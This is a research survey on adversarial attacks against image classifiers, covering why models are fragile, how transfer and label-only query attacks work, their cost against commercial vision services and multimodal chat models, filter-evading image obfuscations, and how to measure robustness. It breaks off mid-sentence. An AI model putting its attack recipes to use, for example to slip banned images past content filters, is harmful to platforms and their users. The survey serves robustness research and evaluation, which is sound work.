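In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues tested how much classifiers rely on an object's surroundings by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Classifiers could often identify the type of object from the background alone. When the background was chosen to mislead them, they misclassified most pictures, even where they recognised the object correctly by itself. More accurate models tended to depend less on the background.

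In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues used pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always identified the pictures by shape, while standard ImageNet networks usually classified them by texture. Training a network on pictures with altered textures made it rely more on shape and become more robust to several kinds of image distortion.

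A model's reliance on texture could help explain why changes to small regions alter its answer. A small circle can hold a patch of texture but not the outline of a vehicle, so a strong false texture might outweigh a correct outline. The background studies are weaker evidence about scattered-region attacks, because they replaced the whole background, while an attacker with four circles changes very little of it.

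It is less certain that large models share the texture bias. In the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay about adversarial examples, one reader says that the bias disappears at scale and seems specific to convolutional networks, the older design that includes ResNet and MobileNet. Another asks whether size alone explains this or developers deliberately corrected the bias. These comments are weak evidence. A model that judges by shape could still be vulnerable to imperceptible perturbations, which need not alter any visible texture.

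### Training rewards average accuracy

Standard training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Resisting an attacker is a different goal, which requires a small loss even after the worst permitted perturbation of each picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

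Goodfellow's team observed that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists perturbations, but that standard training doesn't optimize for this resistance. Adversarial training optimizes for it directly.

A classifier can be accurate on random test points and still be vulnerable to attack. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. But the boundary it had learned was wrong along most of its axes, where it passed inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. Random test points almost never landed in the areas where the boundary was wrong, but an attacker could search for them.

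Recent work suggests what a network may gain by neglecting the worst case. A layer with a limited number of dimensions can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from only 512 numbers. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ (of length 1) and strength $a_i$, reading feature $j$ from the layer's output $h$ gives

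$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it stays small on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features, in a combination that ordinary pictures never produce, so that their interference adds up. This is the additive argument applied to features inside the network instead of colour values.

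Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on small artificial networks from the directions of their features. The calculated attacks pointed almost the same way as those found by projected gradient descent, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. As different networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on vision transformers trained on small pictures also had the predicted structure, though most of these models had an artificially narrow layer to force their features to overlap. The team concludes that this overlap, called superposition, is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

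Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in both directions in toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced superposition. For ResNet18 they had only indirect measures. One was the number of active features, which they counted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's output into a small number of features from a large learned set. In the last group of layers, attacked pictures activated about 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean ones. This is consistent with superposition causing vulnerability, but an attack that worked for some other reason might also activate extra features. Nobody has a method for changing superposition alone in a real model, so how much it contributes to the model's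 vulnerability is unknown.

### Can any classifier avoid the problem?

Some theorists argue that a degree of vulnerability is unavoidable, whatever the model or its training. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit that applies to every possible image classifier. They consider all images of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour values per pixel, and any class that contains at most half of them. For every $c > 0$, the share of the class that can withstand all changes to

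$$2 + c\,n\sqrt{h}$$

colour values is below $2e^{-2c^2}$. For 224-by-224 colour images, setting $c$ to about 1.63 makes that share 1%. Changing some 630 of the 150,528 values is then enough to move more than 99% of the images out of their class.

The proof treats images as points in a network and links two of them if they differ in a single colour value. In such a network, any large group of points has very many neighbours. A large share of a class therefore cannot lie far from its edge, because every image within that distance of them would also belong to the class, and there would be more such images than the class contains.

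This version of the theorem lets the chosen values change by any amount, so the changes may be easy to see. Another version limits the total size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. For ordinary 8-bit images, the same 99% holds at a size of about 6.3. This is equivalent to changing every colour value by about four steps out of 255, a typical attack budget.

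The theorem counts every possible grid of colour values, and almost all of those look like static. Photographs are such a tiny fraction of the total that all of them could belong to the exceptional 1%, which makes the theorem less alarming. It also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who labels pictures on a screen and leaves static unlabelled. Most images that receive a label must then be a small change away from losing it. They interpret this to mean that a few altered pixels can carry meaning, as when someone draws a parachute over a photograph. A good classifier should change its answer in that case.

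People still correctly recognise many of the photographs that models get wrong, although researchers have found small, carefully computed changes that alter human judgements too. A limit on robustness that applies to both people and models can't explain this difference. The limit rules out a classifier that is robust on nearly all possible images, but it doesn't rule out one that handles photographs as well as people do.

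Other theoretical results rest on assumptions closer to real pictures. Dai and Gifford describe earlier work that considers only images produced by a mathematical generator, so the limit depends on the generator. Salvatore and colleagues cite a result for simplified data in which robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning, and the requirement grows as the square root of the number of dimensions. Robustness would then require much more data but would still be possible.

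### Evidence from CLIP

Most of the experiments above used small networks or small pictures. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, and proposed that models are fragile because they accept far too many images as examples of each class. They took random noise and adjusted it by gradient steps until the model confidently recognised it as, say, a bedroom. After collecting many such images, they measured how many independent directions the images varied in:

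$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one direction. $d$ is 1 if all the variance lies along a single line, and it equals the full number of dimensions if the variance is the same in every direction.

Real photographs of one class gave a value of about 20. Images that a standard ResNet-50 accepted gave more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, and those that CLIP accepted gave more than 135,000. CLIP's images looked like noise to a person, yet matched their descriptions about twice as strongly as real photographs usually do. A string of random letters gave almost the same value as the description "a photo of a bedroom". If the accepted images for every class fill nearly the whole space, some of them will lie close to any photograph, and an attacker can reach one with a small change.

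Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower values of $d$. The value was about 250 for the most robust, compared with about 10 for real photographs. Some of the images that the most robust networks accepted were recognisable as horses or dogs.

This is direct evidence that CLIP shares a weakness with ordinary classifiers, despite its different training and much larger dataset, but it is less convincing as an explanation of that weakness. Random noise already varies equally in every direction, so if a model accepts the noise after only a small adjustment, the adjusted images will almost automatically give a high $d$. A high $d$ may therefore be a result of fragility, not its cause. Training a model to lower $d$ and then attacking it would help settle the question, but none of the 18 networks had been trained with that aim.

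## How much skill and access an attacker needs

Farlow and colleagues claim that "very little skill" is enough to attack published models. Whether they are right depends on the method and the target. A low-skill attacker, meaning someone with no machine-learning expertise, can make simple changes to an image, such as rotating it, or run public tools. It is less clear how often this works against a system whose model the attacker cannot see.

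The table below orders five kinds of attack roughly by how much they demand.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What it costs | What the attacker must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits, such as rotation, colour shifts and overlays | Nothing about the model | Minutes with an image editor | Nothing, or whether the edit worked |
| Random noise | Nothing about the model | Minutes | Nothing |
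| Public attack code run on a public model | Which public model resembles the target | Basic programming and some computing time | Nothing |
| Repeated queries to a paid service | Nothing about the model | A fee per query and perhaps a blocked account | The answer to each query |
| Custom optimisation for a physical object | The model or a close surrogate, and how a camera will see the object | Expert work, materials and trials on site | The system's output during trials |

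The gradient version of the scattered-region attack belongs in the third row, because it takes its gradients from a public model.

### Ordinary edits and random noise

Simple edits can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy if the attacker can try several and keep the most effective. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) only rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to roughly 10% of their size. They tried 31 rotations and five shifts in each direction, for a total of 775 combinations per picture, and counted a picture as misclassified if any combination produced a wrong answer. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 76% to 31%. This attack requires only the model's answers. Using gradients to find the best combination worked less well than trying them all, because gradient steps often got stuck at a mediocre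 one.

An attacker who can try only one edit does much worse, at least against a newer backbone. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues applied standard edits to photographs and classified them with a small version of DINOv2. Accuracy was 96.3% on the originals, 96.3% in greyscale, 95.8% after strong JPEG compression and 88.5% after a quarter turn. This study and the previous one used different pictures and classes, so the number of tries does not explain the whole gap between their results. Success also depends on the model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), overlays of geometric patterns succeeded 81.9% of the time against a ResNet-50 and 8.1% of the time against the largest DINOv2.

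Random noise is a poor attack on both large and small models. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, found that random noise barely affected three large CLIP models, even when it changed pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. Other kinds of severe degradation may work better. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) reports that Clarifai's commercial service averaged 44.3% accuracy across 15 severe corruptions from ImageNet-C. But without the service's accuracy on clean images, we cannot tell how many of its errors the corruptions caused.

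### Edits modelled on attempts to evade filters

Simple edits can work for someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter, because the picture may look obviously altered as long as people can still see what it shows. For a 2023 Google study, *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues built a test from 22 transformations that resemble ones they had seen people use against Google's own image filters. Some lay icons, text or a second picture over the original, and others swirl it, shift its lines or repaint it in another style. None requires access to the model.

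For each transformation, the team searched for the settings that most reduced the accuracy of one large classifier. They kept only settings at which a person could still recognise at least 48 of 50 example pictures. They also merged 207 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, so that confusing two breeds of dog would not count as an error. Developers may train on 19 of the transformations, and the other three are for testing only. In the main score, a model gets credit for a picture only if it classifies the picture correctly under all three test transformations, which simulates an attacker who tries each in turn.

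Stimberg's team tested 38 pretrained models. The best from each of five families scored as follows.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under all three test transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Inception ResNet V2 | 97.0% | 8.4% |
| BiT-M ResNet-152x4 | 97.8% | 22.7% |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | 98.8% | 53.4% |
| ViT-B8 | 99.1% | 61.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 88.0% | 55.5% |

Even the best model failed on 38% of the pictures. Older models did far worse, and a single edit was often enough to fool them. Overlaid icons cut the accuracy of Inception ResNet V2 to 22.2%, but that of ViT-B8 only to 88.2%. BiT-M's score may be unfairly low because the researchers tuned the transformations on that model.

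Training on known edits helped little against new ones. After training on all 19 available transformations, a ResNet-200 correctly classified at least 83% of pictures under each of them, but only 6.6% under the three it had not seen. An attacker who invents a new overlay, which takes imagination but no mathematics, therefore keeps an advantage over a filter trained on the old ones.

### How transfer works

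An attacker who wants the change to be hard to see usually needs gradients, and for an unknown target those have to come from a surrogate model. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that public download counts help attackers choose a surrogate, because a handful of models on the sharing site Hugging Face account for most downloads in their category. Few organisations can afford to train such models, so the list of likely candidates is short.

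The second step is to change the picture until the surrogate's features no longer resemble those of the original. If $f$ is the surrogate's backbone, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{f(x+\delta)^\top f(x)}{\lVert f(x+\delta)\rVert \, \lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

The attacker doesn't need to know the target's labels or even its task. Projected gradient descent, which can maximise a classifier's loss, can also minimise the cosine similarity between the features of the altered picture and those of the original. Before computing the similarity, Pulfer's team subtracts the average features of many pictures, because some backbones give all pictures a large shared component, which would make the features of unrelated pictures similar.

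In the third step, the attacker sends the altered picture to the target. The attacker only needs to submit it once and doesn't need to see the output.

A perturbation computed this way often overfits the surrogate and fails on other models. To reduce this problem, attackers use several surrogates at once, or randomly resize and shift the image at every step so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used such random changes with one public CLIP model as the surrogate, and their attack fooled four types of ImageNet classifier 63% to 85% of the time. Without the random changes, success fell to between 0.4% and 11.5%. Getting the attack to transfer took expertise, but Xu's team published the code, so later attackers can do without most of that expertise.

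### Why products with the same backbone are exposed together

If two products share a public backbone, an attack on its features can disable both. Pulfer and colleagues call this a task-agnostic attack. It reduced classification accuracy with the small DINOv2 model from 96.3% to 0.1%, and the same perturbations reduced the score for segmentation, which labels every pixel, from 81.4 to 11.6. Perturbations computed for segmentation alone did less damage to classification, leaving accuracy at 40.6%. The method also ruined image search with DINOv2. When aimed at a different backbone, it ruined the captions written by PaliGemma, a model that describes pictures.

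These perturbations were small. The team fixed their strength at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change $s$ per colour value of

$$20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{s} = 40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 2.55$$

or about two and a half steps out of 255.

How much of this weakness a product inherits depends on how its developer adapted the backbone. Pulfer's team computed perturbations on the public versions of three backbones and tested them on adapted copies. Some copies had been adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, leaving the original weights fixed and training small additions to them. The figures are accuracy under attack on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

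| Backbone | Unchanged, with a new last layer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

The two ways of adapting a backbone that take less compute than full fine-tuning left the product almost defenceless against an attacker who knew which backbone it used. Full fine-tuning stopped most of these attacks, but that result may be too optimistic because the attacker did not try to account for fine-tuning. Ban and Dong, whose work Inkawhich and colleagues discuss, designed perturbations specifically for models that the target will fine-tune later.

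Guessing the wrong backbone makes an attack harder, but the two teams' results differ on how much harder. Pulfer and colleagues found that transfer between backbones was rare and followed no clear pattern, even between sizes of the same model. Inkawhich and colleagues' attacks transferred much better. On pictures of pets, perturbations made with the largest CLIP model among their surrogates reduced the average accuracy of other CLIP models to 16.4%, and perturbations made with two CLIP models and a DINOv2 together reduced it to 4.0%. They allowed changes of up to 16 steps and used the methods against overfitting described above, which probably explains most of the difference.

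Even in these tests, the attack was much weaker when the attacker guessed poorly which model to craft perturbations on. A large DINOv2 had 3.2% accuracy on images perturbed using a smaller DINOv2, 38.1% on those perturbed using two CLIP models, and 70.3% on those perturbed using SWAG, another foundation model.

### Transfer to commercial services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) give the best estimate of what an inexperienced attacker can expect in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They perturbed 200 ImageNet pictures using 180 combinations of surrogate model, training data and attack algorithm, and sent the results to four cloud services. With a combination picked at random, an attacker would have made Alibaba's service miss the correct label about 6% of the time, Amazon's 7%, Baidu's 19% and Google's 23%. More effort did not always help. The one-step fast gradient sign method transferred better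 than iterative projected gradient descent by about seven percentage points, and deeper surrogate models were not reliably better than shallow ones.

Methods designed for transfer do far better. In *StyLess* (2023), perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 changed the top label from Google's service on 85.2% of 1,000 pictures. *S4ST* (2024) tried the harder task of making services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu return a chosen label, and succeeded 69.6% of the time with a single ResNet-50 as surrogate and 91.7% with several surrogates. Xu and colleagues used one fixed pattern for all pictures with the same target label, and misled Google's image search on 53% of 100 pictures and Baidu's on 84%. Across the seven services they tested, including chat assistants that newer models have since replaced, four earlier methods averaged only 7% to 13%.

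These percentages do not form a trend, because each study defines success differently. *StyLess* counts any change of the top label, which may include a change to another accurate label. Xu's figures for image search include results that only resemble the target or come from a related category. Mao's team required the correct label to disappear from all the confident answers. Still, the gap between Mao's averages and the later results is too large for scoring alone to explain, which suggests that the choice of published method matters more than the attacker's skill.

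Transferred attacks can also fail almost completely. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared eleven black-box attacks prepared on ordinary surrogate models. Their success rates ranged from 7% to 90% against a standard ResNet-50, but only from about 1% to 4% against an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

### Querying the target

An attacker without a good surrogate can learn from the target's answers instead. Many services return only a label, with no confidence, so the attacker cannot see whether a change has brought the model closer to an error. Label-only attacks get around this by measuring distance. Let $d$ be a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each colour value, and let $F$ be the label that the service returns. The attacker estimates

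$$g(d) = \min\{\, r > 0 : F(x + r\,d) \ne y \,\}$$

which is the smallest strength $r$ at which the pattern changes the correct label $y$. Trying a strength, then halving the range in which the answer must lie, finds $r$ in a few queries. The attacker then flips the signs in one block of the pattern, and keeps the flip if the required strength falls. The attack succeeds once $r$ is within the perturbation budget.

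The number of queries an attacker needs has dropped sharply. Forcing a chosen label usually takes 5,000 to 50,000 queries, according to Xu and colleagues. Forcing any wrong label is easier, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does it with far fewer queries by starting from a pattern that suits the frequencies in the picture. With changes of up to about 13 steps out of 255, this attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 55% of pictures within 50 queries and on 92% within 500, compared with 6% and 20.5% for HopSkipJump, an older attack. The newer attack succeeded less often against a large CLIP model, at 39.5% and 67.5%.

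Liu's team report that attacks on four commercial labelling services, including Google's and Baidu's, needed only 10 to 20 queries. In the example they describe, changes were limited to about 25 steps, so some may have been noticeable.

At those query counts, cost is hardly an obstacle. One call to a commercial face recognition service costs $0.001 or more, according to *From Head to Tail* (2025). At $0.001 per call, 20 queries cost two cents, and the 25,600 trials that the one-pixel attack needed per ImageNet picture would cost about $26. Chat assistants that accept pictures cost somewhat more. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), an attack using 121 queries per picture cost about 15 cents for GPT-5 and 21 cents for Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. With half as many queries, the attack succeeded on 90% of pictures for GPT-5, 79% for Gemini and 59% for Claude, while an older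 query attack succeeded on at most 1%. A variant avoids the services' fees by sending the same queries to a free model on the attacker's own computer.

Detection may be a bigger problem for attackers than query fees. *From Head to Tail* describes large volumes of similar requests as easy for a provider to detect and cut off. Some queries are also riskier than others, because a picture that a filter flags could get an account suspended. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) presents methods that favour the less risky queries and reduce the total cost of an attack by up to 40% in some settings. Twenty queries are also much harder to spot than 20,000, and Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a defence that looks for series of similar queries, detected none of their attacks.

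### What attackers do in practice

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users, with full knowledge of their software and models. They judged unsophisticated attacks to be more likely than computed perturbations, and "just as hard to defend against". An attacker who can upload any picture seldom has a reason to make only tiny changes. Many of the weaknesses the team found were in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, rather than in any single model. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid picture, the models after it still processed it.

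The same study suggests that attacking is not easy. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component and all the weights. Attacks using physical objects were harder still, because designing the objects took knowledge of both machine learning and the particular model, and the objects worked in some video frames but not others. Evtimov's team does not name the products or count attacks, so these findings rest on the judgement of well-placed insiders rather than on measurement.

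Evidence of gradient attacks by criminals is scarce. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no real attacker who computes gradients. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited that work when noting the lack of concrete evidence. Both papers are about network intrusion detection, where gradient attacks are harder to carry out than on images.

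*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" cases, most of them from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. It found that in some cases academics had attacked real products without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks.

Crude image attacks are common. Stimberg and colleagues write that people use altered images against online platforms daily and at scale. An investigator can see an overlay but may never notice a faint perturbation that worked, so the absence of known subtle attacks is weaker evidence that they don't happen than it would be for crude ones.

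### Help from AI systems

AI coding agents could lower the skill an attacker needs by writing and adapting attack code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research code. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% and 21%, respectively.

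Breaking a defence takes specialist skill and is much harder than what most attackers need to do. Running a known attack on an undefended public classifier takes only a short program, which an agent can easily write. The agents tested date from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so the 21% is best read as a lower bound for current agents. Carlini's team did not test people, so how much such an agent helps a novice remains unmeasured.

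### Effort and payoff

Even if the laboratory results are correct, they may not matter much in practice. A researcher knows the labels, can discard failures and reports an average, while a real attacker may get only one chance against a system of unknown design. Pulfer and colleagues say that resizing or flipping a picture can undo their perturbations, and many services resize every upload. An attacker can also often reach the same goal by easier means. Evtimov and colleagues therefore advise operators to weigh what an attacker stands to gain against how difficult the attack would be, and to make it more difficult where they can't remove the weakness.

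The strength of this objection depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time and attempts are independent. Someone who can try 20 times without consequences has a probability of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, of succeeding at least once. A spammer uploading variants of a banned picture is in roughly that position, and even Mao's success rates for inexperienced attackers would be good enough for them. A person trying to get past a guarded camera has a 90% chance of being caught on the first attempt.

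## How to measure robustness on part of ImageNet

Most robustness tests on ImageNet use a fraction of its 50,000 validation images, mainly because attacks are slow. An accuracy test runs the model once per image, but a strong attack can run it thousands of times. In *ROBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) measured about 48 seconds per image for one standard set of attacks on a ResNet-50. At that rate, 1,000 images take about 13 hours and the full validation set takes about four weeks.

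Subsets can also make a test more relevant, since someone protecting street cameras has little use for ImageNet's many dog breeds. Comparisons with people need subsets too, because few volunteers could choose among 1,000 labels. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people sorted pictures covered by geometric patterns into ten easy classes. They saw 25 pictures at each of four pattern strengths, and their average accuracy was above 93% at every strength.

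### Kinds of subset

| Subset | Contents | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | Ten easily distinguished classes | Whether an attack works at all, and how models compare with people |
| ImageNet-100 | Every tenth class | How training methods compare, at lower cost |
| Classes picked for a setting | For example, vehicles and other street objects | How a model handles the objects that matter in one use |
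| ImageNet-C | Validation images with added noise, blur, weather or digital distortion | Average accuracy when images degrade without an attacker |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions from 200 classes | Whether a model recognises objects in unfamiliar styles |
| ImageNet-Patch | 5,000 validation images, each with ten ready-made patches | A quick first check against patches |

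Imagenette's classes include churches, golf balls, parachutes and garbage trucks. Confusing any two of these is a serious error, so a successful attack on Imagenette is good evidence of a weakness. Because the classes are so different, resisting an attack is much weaker evidence of robustness. On Imagewoof, a companion set of ten dog breeds, many errors would be harmless in practice, so a successful attack is less convincing evidence of a serious weakness.

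Imagenette's validation set can also mislead anyone testing a model pretrained on ImageNet. It holds 30% of Imagenette's pictures, which is at least 2,300 if Imagenette includes everything in its ten classes. ImageNet has only 500 validation images for those classes, so most of the pictures must come from ImageNet's training set, which the model was trained on. A tester can avoid this by taking the ten classes from ImageNet's own validation set.

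ImageNet-100 is large enough to train on and much cheaper than the full dataset. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used it to adversarially train 48 models and test them against attacks that they had not met in training. One of the six test attacks limits the sum of all the changes to the image. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG compression, or add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern. The score for an attack $A$ combines six strengths, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$:

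$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack, and ATA is the best accuracy the team reached by training specifically against that attack. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as one trained for the attack. A model trained to resist changes of up to 32 steps per colour value scored 88.1 against that kind of change, but averaged only 31.8 on the six unfamiliar attacks. Testing at several strengths also mattered, because one adversarially trained model seemed to resist slight warping but failed when the warping was stronger.

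Choosing classes to match a setting, as Farlow's team did for its urban study, makes the objects relevant but doesn't ensure that the photographs resemble those taken in that setting. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognise types of shop in Google Street View pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico. Error rates roughly doubled on pictures from France, where buildings and shop signs look different. An operator in one city should therefore add pictures from its own cameras to any selection from ImageNet.

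### Subsets with altered or unusual images

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, add up a model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ for corruption $c$ over the strengths $s$, and divide by the same sum for the older classifier AlexNet:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

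The division keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Kang and colleagues optimised the fog and snow in their attacks against each model and showed that such average results can be far from the worst case. Random versions of their attacks hardly affected the classifiers, while optimised versions caused confident errors. Light optimised snow did more damage than heavy random snow.

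Artificial corruption can still predict performance on real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry pictures and found that results on ImageNet-C's artificial blur tracked results on the real blur. But critics quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argue that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it assumes that a model has no information about a corruption even after processing many images affected by it. For example, a fixed camera with a dirty lens produces the same blur every day, and its operator could adapt the model to that blur.

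ImageNet-R shows why a subset needs its own baseline. A ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions but only 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes, so the change of style added 56 points to its error rate. Comparing the result with the model's usual error rate on all 1,000 classes, 23.9%, would have put the increase at 40 points. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the 200 classes partly so that errors would be obvious, avoiding pairs such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

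To build the *ImageNet-Patch* dataset, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) computed ten square patches, each covering about 5% of a picture and designed to make a classifier output a particular label, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They optimised the patches on three older classifiers at once, and rotated and shifted them at random so that they would work in different positions. A tester only has to run a model on pictures that already contain the patches. Errors reveal a weakness, but a model that does well may still be vulnerable, because a patch computed for that model would probably cause more errors. Pintor's team describes the dataset as a first, approximate check.

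The term "success rate" also has a narrower meaning in that study. It counts only images that receive the patch's intended label, which was 1.7% for a MobileNet. The same model's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 54.1%, so the patches turned at least 26.6% of its correct answers wrong:

$$\frac{73.7 - 54.1}{73.7} \approx 26.6\%$$

This is a minimum because the model may now correctly classify some pictures it originally got wrong, which offsets some of the new errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared this shortcut with the true attack success rate in 684 combinations of model and attack, and found that the shortcut underestimated the rate by 3.1 points on average.

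### Defining the attack

The tester first has to decide what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Limiting how much each colour value can change suits a service that accepts uploaded files, because the attacker controls every pixel. Croce and colleagues warn that attacks on physical scenes are usually very different.

Any single budget is partly arbitrary. Maho and colleagues instead measure how much distortion it takes to halve a model's accuracy. They found that accuracy $\eta$ falls roughly exponentially with the distortion $D$:

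$$\eta(D) = \eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D}, \qquad D_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ describes how quickly accuracy falls, and $D$ is the root-mean-square change per colour value, in steps out of 255. For MobileNetV2, $D_{1/2}$ was 0.09 when the attacker had full access to the model and 2.90 when the attacker saw only its labels. A $D$ of 0.09 is equivalent to changing fewer than 1% of the colour values by one step.

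Across the 16 models tested, robustness to white-box attacks was negatively correlated with robustness to black-box attacks. An operator who keeps a model secret would therefore learn little from a white-box ranking about how it compares with others, although the white-box result is still a useful worst case.

### Choosing the images and labels

The tester should choose the images before seeing how the model or the attack performs on them. For RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 ImageNet validation images at random and published the list so that everyone would use the same ones. Pintor's team tested its patches on those 5,000 images but computed them on others, since patches might work only on the images used to design them.

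*PIDformer* (2024) describes ImageNet-A as a set of real photographs that its makers filtered to fool ImageNet classifiers. The dataset can be used to test whether a new model handles images that older models misclassified, but not to measure how often a model fails on ordinary photographs.

A similar bias can enter by accident. Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 images correctly but has less than 50% confidence in 200 of them. An attack changes the label of 80% of the doubtful images and 20% of the others. The attack success rate over all the images is

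$$\frac{0.8 \times 200 + 0.2 \times 800}{1{,}000} = 32\%$$

Testing only the doubtful images would give 80%. Measuring the drop in confidence can reverse the bias, because an image that starts at 45% confidence can lose at most 45 points, while one that starts at 95% can lose up to 95.

Measured robustness also depends on which labels the tester allows. Suppose an attacked picture of a church gets 15% confidence for "church" and 40% for "palace", while the nine other Imagenette labels together get 1%. With all 1,000 labels available, the classifier is wrong. If the tester allows only the ten Imagenette labels, "palace" is excluded and the confidence in "church" becomes 15/16, or about 94%. The same output then counts as a correct and confident answer. Restricting the labels is fair in a comparison with people who choose from the same ten, but the result does not apply to a product that uses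 all 1,000.

### Preprocessing and real pixel values

Each model expects images of a certain size, with colour values on a certain scale, and preparing them incorrectly can cause errors that look like fragility. Croce and colleagues found that even different versions of the same software library changed a model's accuracy on clean images by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images out of 5,000.

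The size of the change a budget allows also depends on the scale of the colour values. Some models take values from 0 to 1, and others from −1 to 1. A change of 0.03 is about 7.7 steps out of 255 on the first scale but 3.8 on the second. Maho and colleagues therefore recommend measuring changes on the original pixel scale. They also recommend rounding the attacked image to whole pixel values before testing it, since an attacker who submits a picture file can't send the fractional values that many attack programs produce.

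Models with different input sizes are not fully comparable even under the same pixel budget, because an attacker can change more values in a larger image. RobustBench allows this difference and treats image size as part of the model's design.

### Why one attack is not enough

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested one classifier whose accuracy was 89.5% under one gradient attack and 0% under another with the same budget.

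One cause of such failures lies in the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the confidence $p_y$ in the correct label. Its gradient is

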